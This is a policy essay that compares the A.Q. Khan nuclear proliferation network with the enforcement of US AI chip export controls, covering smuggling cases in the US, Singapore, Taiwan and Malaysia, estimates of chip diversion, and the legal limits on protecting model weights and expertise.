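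Both accounts have some merit. Italy and Germany, where the ship's owner was based, had both joined the initiative at the start, and the operation was just what its members had promised to carry out. But American intelligence had begun to penetrate the network by 2000, before the initiative existed, and Italy did not need a new agreement to remove containers from a ship in Taranto. The seizure would probably have happened without the initiative, so it is weak evidence that the initiative works, although the habit of cooperation may have made later requests easier to answer.

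### Does the absence of another network prove success?

On the twentieth anniversary of the seizure, RUSI found that there had been no network quite like Khan's since. The reforms probably deserve some of the credit. A broker who wanted to place a large order for centrifuge parts today would find fewer countries where the work was legal, and manufacturers have learned from the Khan cases what such an order might be for.

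A lack of customers is one of at least two other explanations. Libya gave up its programme, and Iran and North Korea now have their own centrifuge industries. Khan's prices were high and much of his equipment was poor, so a government with competent engineers has good reason to buy individual parts and do the rest itself. RUSI reports that Iran and North Korea have relied extensively on their own illicit purchasing, using methods that Khan developed for Pakistan in the 1970s and 1980s. It adds that more information is now public and more companies can make the necessary parts.

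The other is that Khan was an unusual seller. He had working designs, a stock of retired machines and almost no supervision. Few people have been in that position, and stricter licensing in Malaysia or Dubai has little effect on whether someone else will be.

Iran's and North Korea's purchases are the best test of the controls, because demand there has not disappeared. Albright and colleagues describe buyers who still name false end-users and send goods through countries with weak controls, much as Khan's network did. They argue that controls nevertheless slow such programmes and help governments detect them earlier. The delay is plausible, because a buyer who must hide every order will pay more and wait longer. But a slowed programme can still succeed, and North Korea has tested nuclear weapons despite the controls.

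Detection may also be getting worse. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Two years later a private research group showed the Security Council satellite images of ships apparently loading banned cargo in the country, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Στο Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας του ΟΗΕ τα πυρηνικά της Β. Κορέας* (2026). The images suggest that outsiders now have to do some of the work that UN experts used to do, although they concern breaches of sanctions in general and do not show a trade in centrifuges.

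Another network could also exist that no one has exposed. Khan's network offered centrifuges to Iran in 1987, and governments did not shut it down until after the seizure in 2003. On a similar timeline, a network that began selling in 2012 might still be operating undetected.

RUSI warns that North Korea could pose a threat like Khan's, because it has mastered much of the technology and needs money. It has already built a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea's leaders would probably approve any sales of nuclear technology, so no North Korean prosecutor would charge the sellers. Other countries could still act against suppliers, shippers and banks on their own territory under the export laws that Resolution 1540 requires. Most of these countries still lack comprehensive export laws, judging by the Peddling Peril Index.

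## Do AI chip export controls fail in the same way?

AI chip export controls fail in several of the same ways. Prosecutors and customs officers describe buyers who named false end-users and sent goods to China through third countries, much as Khan's suppliers sent centrifuge parts through Dubai. In Singapore and Taiwan, the charges reported so far are for fraud, money laundering, forgery and breach of trust, because the export rules at issue are American. But a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, which gives the US government more control over the trade than any government had over centrifuge parts. Customers abroad can also rent the chips' computing power without moving the chips, a problem that centrifuges did not pose.

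### What the American rules cover

AI chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models, and those most in demand come from the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, began restricting advanced chips as a class in October 2022. A year later it tightened the limits and barred exports of the chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China.

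The US has since both tightened and loosened the limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. By late 2026 the Trump administration allowed sales to China of the H200, a stronger chip, case by case, although Nvidia said it had stopped making them.

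The latest change is an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also requires a licence for chips sent to any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power.

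The United States claims jurisdiction over the chips even after they leave the country. Its export rules cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, and they can apply to a later owner who took no part in the original sale. A Malaysian company may need American permission to resell a controlled server even if Malaysian law allows the sale. But the United States may still find it hard to punish a company that has no people or property on American soil.

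### How many chips reached China?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gives the fullest public estimate. It estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, because newer chips do more work and each counts as several H100s. Those chips would provide roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

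Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The supply-side estimate starts with the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its median assumption, informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diverted chips are discovered. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

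On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled up the result, assuming that about four-fifths of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. This gives a median of about 700,000 smuggled chips. The model draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity, and the final estimate is a weighted average of the two sets of results.

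The supply-side estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. Assuming that smugglers are caught 80 per cent of the time gives a total one-eighth as large as assuming 10 per cent. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote.

Most of the total also comes from just two cases. Those concerning the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. No court has ruled on the allegations in either case, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by letting its model count only part of the alleged quantities.

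The evidence on demand is better than one might expect for a black market. Selling the chips is not illegal within China, so dealers advertise and reporters can telephone them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000, but this is only modest support because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

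The evidence therefore supports a total in the hundreds of thousands much better than it supports any particular figure. Even the low end of the range shows that the controls leak on a large scale.

### The cases so far

The table lists the main cases by where they were brought. Nearly everything in it is an allegation that no court has yet tested.

| Place | Accused | Charges | Alleged conduct | Position in late 2026 |
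|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A co-founder of Super Micro, and others | Illegally diverting chips to China | Sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed most of them on | Co-founder pleaded not guilty |
| United States | Greg Lui | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Shipping servers worth $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested on 1 October |
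| Singapore | Five people and six companies | Fraud; dealing in goods linked to crime | Lying to server suppliers about the end-user, or buying the servers afterwards | Awaiting trial |
| Taiwan | Nine people, including an Nvidia manager | Forgery and breach of trust | Sending 74 servers to China through Japan and Indonesia, and trying to send 56 more | Indicted in August |
| Malaysia | No one named | None reported | Re-exporting servers under false declarations | Customs seized 102 servers |

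American prosecutors can charge the export offence itself. Their indictment over Super Micro says the company buying the servers could not have stored or used so many, and it traces $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025. The charges against Lui, who owns a California computer company, concern 2023 and 2024. In one transaction, he allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million using false papers about their destination (The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*). The servers went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer in China, according to Outlook India. He could face more than 20 years in prison if convicted on all counts.

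In November 2026, the Justice and Commerce departments said they had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, Business Today reports. That is already more people than Breivik and Toft counted in eight countries for the whole Khan network. One smaller case on Epoch AI's list, involving 1,776 H100s, ended in a plea deal.

The Taiwanese case shows most clearly how a manufacturer's own checks can fail. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* describes the August 2026 indictment. Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary required customers to pass checks by its own staff and Nvidia's, including an in-person visit for orders of eight or more servers. Prosecutors allege that a local company, Flying Tiger, pretended to have rented enough data-centre space for the servers it wanted. An Nvidia manager and a Super Micro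 employee allegedly took unsuspecting colleagues to the site and hid from them that the space was not rented. Super Micro then agreed to sell 130 servers.

Prosecutors want five years in prison for the Nvidia manager. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing, and both companies say they are cooperating. Nvidia's chief executive said Super Micro needed to improve its controls, while Super Micro called for solutions across the industry.

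In July 2026, prosecutors in Singapore charged four companies, including Aperia International, with making false claims when they bought servers. They later brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a director of one company and an executive of another, over the purchase of 917 servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025. They allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to a crime by Aperia. Each charge carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The authorities have also frozen a property worth about S$55 million.

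Malaysia has mostly seized goods. In June 2026 its customs officers stopped 72 servers, and on 15 October they stopped another 30 at Kuala Lumpur airport. The sender had declared those 30, worth about $12 million, as electronic components. The officers linked both shipments to a group that they believe made five attempts. If each server held eight chips, which is common, the two seizures came to about 800 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025.

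### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore whose subsidiary, Speedmatrix, runs its data centres in Malaysia. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Megaspeed may have sent the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, to China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or at other sites.

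A later investigation by the technology publication The Information alleged that a network of companies linked to Megaspeed had helped move a larger number of chips into China, about 240,000, worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters said it could not independently verify this. The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile, because The Information described H100s, H200s and some older A100s, while Epoch AI assumes that most of the missing Megaspeed chips are from the newer Blackwell generation. The reports may describe different shipments, or one of them may be wrong. If the larger figure were right, this network would account for about half of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate.

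Governments have been more cautious. After months of inquiry, Malaysia's trade ministry had not established whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. Singapore is still investigating. Megaspeed says it follows American export rules and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police and interviewed the company's chief executive. According to the government, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments described the case in public on 17 November 2026, and had announced no charges by then.

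Shipments may have continued in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large deliveries of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

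The delay can be compared to the years when American agencies watched Khan's network without stopping it, but there is no public evidence that anyone let the Megaspeed shipments continue in order to learn more about the buyers. If Nvidia is right about the permission, it is more likely that officials did not think they had enough proof to stop the sales.

### Six questions for Malaysia and Singapore

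In 2004, Malaysian police could find no law that SCOPE had broken by making centrifuge parts. But since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced AI chips developed in the United States, even if the chips are only passing through the country. Customs officers can therefore stop a shipment under Malaysian law, without relying on American law.

Malaysia's trade ministry imposed the requirement under the catch-all control in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, without adding the chips to the act's list of controlled goods. This could make the requirement hard to enforce in court, because parliament wrote the catch-all for goods used in weapons of mass destruction. Someone who buys chips to train a commercial chatbot could argue that the control does not apply to him because he does not intend to build such a weapon. The requirement also probably does not cover chips that left Malaysia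 before the ministry announced it, which may limit what investigators can do about Speedmatrix even if they find that it re-exported some of its stock.

It is still unclear whether prosecutors in Malaysia can prove that a company knew it was shipping controlled chips. Penalties under the 2010 act depend heavily on intent, and a freight company can plausibly say it believed a declaration that the cargo was electronic components. Officials have not disclosed the origin or destination of the servers they seized in October. No court case there has yet established what sentence a chip smuggler would receive.

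Singapore's government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the American list of controlled goods has no force in its courts. It does prosecute fraud and breaches of its own laws. A company that told Dell or Super Micro it would use servers itself, while planning to resell them, may have obtained them by deception.

Singapore's fraud charge is a substitute offence, like the forgery charge against the pizzeria owner in the Swedish case, but it fits the conduct better. American rules require the supplier to ask who will use the servers, so a dishonest buyer has to lie, and that lie is a crime in Singapore regardless of Singapore's position on the American rules. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the servers reached China. Once they can show that the first sale was fraudulent, they can also charge later buyers who had reason to suspect it. The penalty is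 serious, with a maximum of ten years on each charge, double what Taiwan's prosecutors are seeking for the Nvidia manager.

The method's weakness is that it requires someone to have been deceived. If the seller's staff knew where the servers were going, as American prosecutors allege of some Super Micro employees, it is harder to say who the victim was. Taiwan's charge of breach of trust partly solves this by treating the employer as the victim. But a buyer who intended to use the chips and decided a year later to resell them may have deceived nobody. Singapore would need an export rule of its own to cover that resale.

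Detection remains the hardest problem in Singapore and Malaysia. Both handle a huge legitimate trade in electronics, and a server for a local data centre looks the same as one bound for China. Most of the evidence of false statements is in American manufacturers' files, which helps explain why investigators have worked closely with Washington. Singapore's police joined American agents at Megaspeed even though their government does not enforce the American controls. That is better cooperation than German prosecutors got from South Africa in Lerch's case, although it has not yet produced a conviction.

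### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important legal difference is that no treaty or UN resolution requires countries to control the trade in AI chips. Governments disputed what the NPT required of them, but nearly all had accepted that the spread of nuclear weapons was a common danger, and Resolution 1540 has required them to control nuclear-related trade since 2004. Singapore can ignore an American rule on AI chips without breaking any international commitment, and China regards the chips as goods that its companies are entitled to buy.

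American chip policy has also been less consistent than nuclear policy. Sales of the H20 to China went from permitted to restricted and back again in 2025. Officials in Malaysia might reasonably ask why they should spend money on stopping chips that Washington may license for China a few months later. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was restricted, although the most sought-after were Blackwells, which had never been legal to sell there.

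Washington can use its licences as leverage. Under the November rule, when BIS decides whether to license chips for a country, it will consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A government that wants data centres thus has a commercial reason to police them. The NSG had little to offer a country such as Malaysia in 2003, which had little need of enrichment equipment.

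This leverage exists because very few companies make the chips. Khan's network could place work with a machine shop near Kuala Lumpur, and when one supplier refused, it could often find another. Smugglers cannot have an advanced AI chip made in a workshop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, would produce only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. The article argues for keeping the controls, so its author had reason to stress the gap, but the estimate rests on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories.

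A single maker can refuse to supply a customer anywhere in the world. A "no sell" listing like Megaspeed's is meant to do this. The maker's checks can also catch orders that a customs officer would miss. But the maker profits from each sale, and the chips pass through server manufacturers, resellers and cloud companies before anyone installs them. The Taiwanese indictment alleges that people at several of those stages worked together.

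Chip smuggling also involves far larger quantities. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, while Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled in two years. The larger volume makes detection harder, but partly effective controls are more useful against chip smuggling than against centrifuge sales. By the experts' rule of thumb, 3,000 centrifuges can produce enough uranium for one bomb a year, so a tenth of Libya's order could still have produced enough for a bomb about every three years. A company that obtains a tenth of the chips it wants has about a tenth of the computing power it wants, and will fall behind competitors who can buy freely. Controls that stop half the trade could therefore slow a rival's AI industry considerably, even though they would be a poor defence against nuclear weapons.

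Renting chips has no counterpart in the Khan affair. A Chinese company can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and bring back the result without any chip crossing a border. For several years this seemed to be legal. The 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included chips that the entity rented in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) argues that this helps explain why Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips, so it understates how much American computing power Chinese companies have used.

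The November rule restricts renting by placing obligations on the exporter. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The National Law Review calculates that this threshold equals about 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s. Being aware of a high probability that the data centre does or will do this counts as knowing. The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, the exporter is presumed to have known unless it can resolve the doubt.

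The new rule goes further than the catch-all controls of the Khan period, which let a supplier avoid liability if he had asked no questions and nobody had warned him. Under the new rule, SCOPE's managers could not have relied on Tinner's secrecy about his drawings. A data centre can also breach the rule after its chips arrive, without buying anything more, by taking on too much Chinese business.

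BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting. The National Law Review mocks the claim, and many companies that relied on the earlier understanding will probably contest it. A defendant who followed what appeared to be the law has a much better defence than Slebos or Truppel did, since officials had warned both of them directly. Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

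### Enforcement and the Chip Security Act

In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, one of the bills in Congress that would make diversion easier to detect. It would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The House of Representatives still had to approve the bill. Rewards might have been useful against Khan's suppliers, since a company doctor's report started the German case against NTG. Some of the people who knew most about the Taiwanese scheme were employees of the companies it deceived.

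The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring makers to track advanced chips after export. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which covers the House Foreign Affairs Committee's vote in March 2026, lists its main provisions as a system for verifying a chip's location and a duty to report suspected diversion to the government. In early December, the last of the congressional leaders concerned agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act had not yet become law, but it was likely to, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

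The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. Another proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate rented computing power (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Congress is considering granting this authority, which suggests some doubt about whether the November rule has a firm legal basis without it.

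Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. At the end of November, Nvidia changed course and said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets Nvidia confirm the identity and location of chips during a BIS inspection. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of some 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the software still does not cover most chips. Nvidia has not said what will happen to a customer that fails to comply.

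Even so, no such tool existed for centrifuge parts, which officials could check after delivery only by inspecting them in person. If the software works as intended, it could have shown that the servers Flying Tiger bought were no longer in Taiwan, without a physical inspection. It would have been less useful against renting, because a chip that a Chinese company uses remotely stays where its owner said it would be.

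## Can law stop the spread of model weights and expertise?

Law can punish some of the people who take model weights or technical knowledge, and it probably deters others, but it cannot undo the copying. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies the file has the model. The Netherlands faced a similar loss when Khan left with centrifuge designs, and its only conviction of him was overturned on appeal. The best-known American prosecution over AI secrets led to a prison sentence of just under a year in September 2026. The United States has withdrawn its export rule for weights, and theft laws do not cover weights that their owner publishes.

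### Khan's departure and Veerman's warnings

Khan worked with Frits Veerman, a technical photographer, at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did centrifuge work for Urenco. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an internal memo on how the state had treated Veerman, records what he reported and when. According to Veerman, Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman also said he was offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once.

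Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975, and called again when nothing seemed to happen. Both times he spoke to a director's secretary, and the ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he told his supervisor he was surprised that a foreign colleague saw material for which he himself had needed a security check. He spoke cautiously because he knew the supervisor and Khan were on good terms. He did not give the parent company's management a detailed account until September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, at a meeting with an officer of the Dutch security service present.

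In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman, asking him to photograph items that were state secrets. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He later told the security service that one manager had asked him for it several times, saying it would be dangerous for the company if the police got hold of it and better to burn it. Veerman kept the letter. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The security service did not interview him again until July 1979.

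The Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that Veerman's reports had led to his dismissal. (The ministry's memo dates this finding to both 2020 and 2021, but Urenco (2020) responded to it in July 2020.) Veerman also accused the government of intimidating him and recalled about 30 interviews with the security service and the police. The ministry found records of three interviews with the security service and no sign of intimidation. However, many of the records no longer exist, and the ministry had an interest in the answer because it was deciding whether the state owed compensation.

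Listening to Veerman probably would not have kept the designs in the Netherlands. The only warnings that the ministry could date to 1975 were the anonymous calls, which may not have named Khan. Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had alerted his superiors while Khan was still at FDO, but an official working group had dated his report to September 1976. The government may not have needed his warning, since, according to Dawn, Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister, received information about the theft in 1975. The later warnings could still have been useful, because Khan was writing to former colleagues for more secrets and an investigation in 1977 might have cut off their help.

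The Dutch authorities did not open an investigation until 1979. The official working group then reported that it could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or passed them to a foreign power, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. In November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for stealing enrichment secrets. Dawn's *Khan’s friend jailed for nuclear exports* reports that an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality two years later and that the government declined to pursue the matter. Pakistan's enrichment plant was already running by then. A new trial could have punished Khan only if he had come back, and it could not have recovered the designs.

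### What the network passed on

By the time the network collapsed, it had put much of its knowledge onto computers. In its 2008 report on Libya, quoted by The Independent, the IAEA warned that electronic files made the information easier to use and spread. It called the electronic material "a matter of serious concern", according to Dawn. The files covered weapon design as well as centrifuges, and people could e-mail them or carry them on memory sticks, the Los Angeles Times reported. Members of the network also had a document on casting uranium metal for warheads that was more recent than a related one found in Iran.

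To replace the parts seized from the BBC China, Libya would have had to buy them again. It might have lost nothing if the seized cargo had been a memory stick, because the sender could have kept the files and sent them again.

Building an enrichment plant took more than drawings, however. Khan kept asking for help after he left with the designs, and a lawyer for FDO recalled that investigators had also examined parts the company sent to Pakistan at Khan's request. In South Africa, Meyer needed Geiges's help with the Pakistani drawings, and Libya was short of engineers. Training was one of the most valuable services the network sold because buyers needed people who could explain what the drawings left out.

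International reporting rules largely missed the trade in technical data and assistance. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* (Albright, 2023), which draws on the Swiss court records of the Tinner case, notes that export control regimes cover both, but that the annexes to the Additional Protocol under-represent them. Governments report under the annexes once a year on manufacturing and every quarter on exports (Goodman and Stern, 2023, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*). Albright found that the Tinners' training and centrifuge data for Libya remained almost invisible to the authorities until Libya gave up its programme.

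Albright wants the annexes to cover technology more fully. That would give governments a reason to ask firms about training courses and drawings, but the Tinners were unlikely to volunteer the answers. A course in a Dubai workshop may leave no record outside the companies involved, unlike a lathe, which left import records in South Africa that investigators could trace.

### How weights differ from centrifuge parts

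Model weights can leave a data centre over an ordinary internet connection, so customs officers cannot inspect them. The owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft. Nobody can recall the copies or even be sure of finding them all. The Swiss government, for example, ordered the Tinner files destroyed but overlooked a set in its own prosecutors' archive. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA appeared on a file-sharing network within about a week of being offered only to approved researchers, and Meta could not get them back.

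Weights are also easier to use than centrifuge drawings. A thief who has suitable chips can run the model almost at once, without the skills of the people who trained it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls are better at limiting how many people a thief can serve with a stolen model than at stopping him from using it.

The size of a large model's weights gives the owner some protection against theft over a network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, twice the volume of the seized Tinner files. If a company lets no more than one gigabyte an hour leave its systems, copying that model out would take about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit doesn't help against an insider who can remove a drive, because a terabyte fits on an ordinary portable one.

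In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a study of how to secure model weights. It identified 38 ways to attack them, from bribing employees to breaking into the data centre, and defined five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand the most capable states. RAND advised companies to keep fewer copies, give fewer people access and watch for insiders. It judged that no company could yet reach the highest level without government help.

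Some developers have since strengthened their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced new protections for its weights, including limits on outgoing data, designed mainly to stop attackers other than the most capable states. Lawmakers have also begun to impose security duties on developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattack, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Such duties apply before a theft, when they can still prevent one. Urenco's partners would have benefited from stricter duties in the 1970s. David Albright has said that the Netherlands, Germany and China were once lax about securing dangerous technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010).

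### The laws that apply to weights

Khan took state secrets, but the weights of a commercial model are usually unclassified private property. American prosecutors would therefore probably rely on the two main offences in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Theft of trade secrets covers valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Economic espionage covers stealing such information if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

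Neither offence stops an owner who wants to sell or send the weights abroad. Export controls are meant to do that. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips and the renting of computing power, so it does not fill this gap.

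| American law | What it does | Stolen weights | Weights the owner publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Punishes taking secret business information | Covered | Not covered |
| Economic espionage | Punishes the same theft if meant to benefit a foreign government | Covered, with proof of that purpose | Not covered |
| January 2025 export rule | Would have required a licence for the most heavily trained models | Withdrawn | Exempt |
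| Catch-all control | Requires a licence if the exporter knows of certain weapons uses | Probably covered | Generally not covered |

The catch-all control depends on what the exporter knows, which is as much a weakness for model weights as it was for aluminium tubes. The problem is worse with general-purpose models, because a buyer can use the same model for customer service and weapons research, and the seller may have no way to tell.

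### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The leading AI case concerns chips and data centres, but it tests laws that would also apply to weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's AI processors and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded them to his own computer.

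Meanwhile, Ding had discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated, which said that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. While he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his identity card so he would seem to be at the office.

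In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, months after his last upload, which weakened the prosecution's case.

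Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each trade-secret count up to ten, according to Hals in *La condamnation d'un ancien ingénieur de Google pour vol de secrets*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the conduct, which he called a "systematic, brazen effort". In his August ruling he had found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Atkins (2026) in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

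Intent was also hard to prove against Slebos and others in the Khan affair, but prosecutors in those cases often lacked evidence because it was abroad. In the Google case, the company's records were in the United States and its staff could testify. The sentence was still short, probably partly because American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, which is hard to show when the owner still has everything the thief copied. Someone who stole model weights could benefit from the same argument, although a court might value a finished model much more highly.

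Ding's conviction is still a better result for prosecutors than Lerch's first case in Germany, where a charge over business secrets ended in acquittal. But Ding is appealing, and in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped another trade-secrets prosecution a few days into the trial. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reports that the case, against Chinese steel companies accused of stealing a method for making a white pigment, was 15 years old.

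The government has also used sanctions, as it did against Khan's associates in 2009. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes them as his business network. Sanctions can make it harder for these companies to do business with Americans, but they don't remove anything the companies may have learned from the files.

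### Expertise and the freedom to change jobs

American export law also covers knowledge that passes from one person to another. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even in an office in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule exempts permanent residents, and Ding became one in 2021, a year before he began copying files. Google would therefore not have needed a deemed-export licence to let him see controlled technology.

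Controls on technical assistance apply to a person who trains a customer's staff or solves a customer's problems. EU law requires providers to get permission for such help with listed dual-use items if they know of an intended use in weapons. In October 2022 the United States went further and required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they worked at those factories. A government could write a similar rule for people who train large AI models. But a chip factory is easy to identify, while an engineer can use a video call to give advice on training a model, and the authorities may never learn of it.

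These controls generally exclude published research and are difficult to apply to general skill. A researcher who changes companies may not take secret files but may use the skills he has learned. California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Supporters of this policy argue that it spreads good ideas and keeps employers from controlling workers' careers. A law strict enough to keep all AI expertise in one country would have to limit where thousands of innocent people could work or travel.

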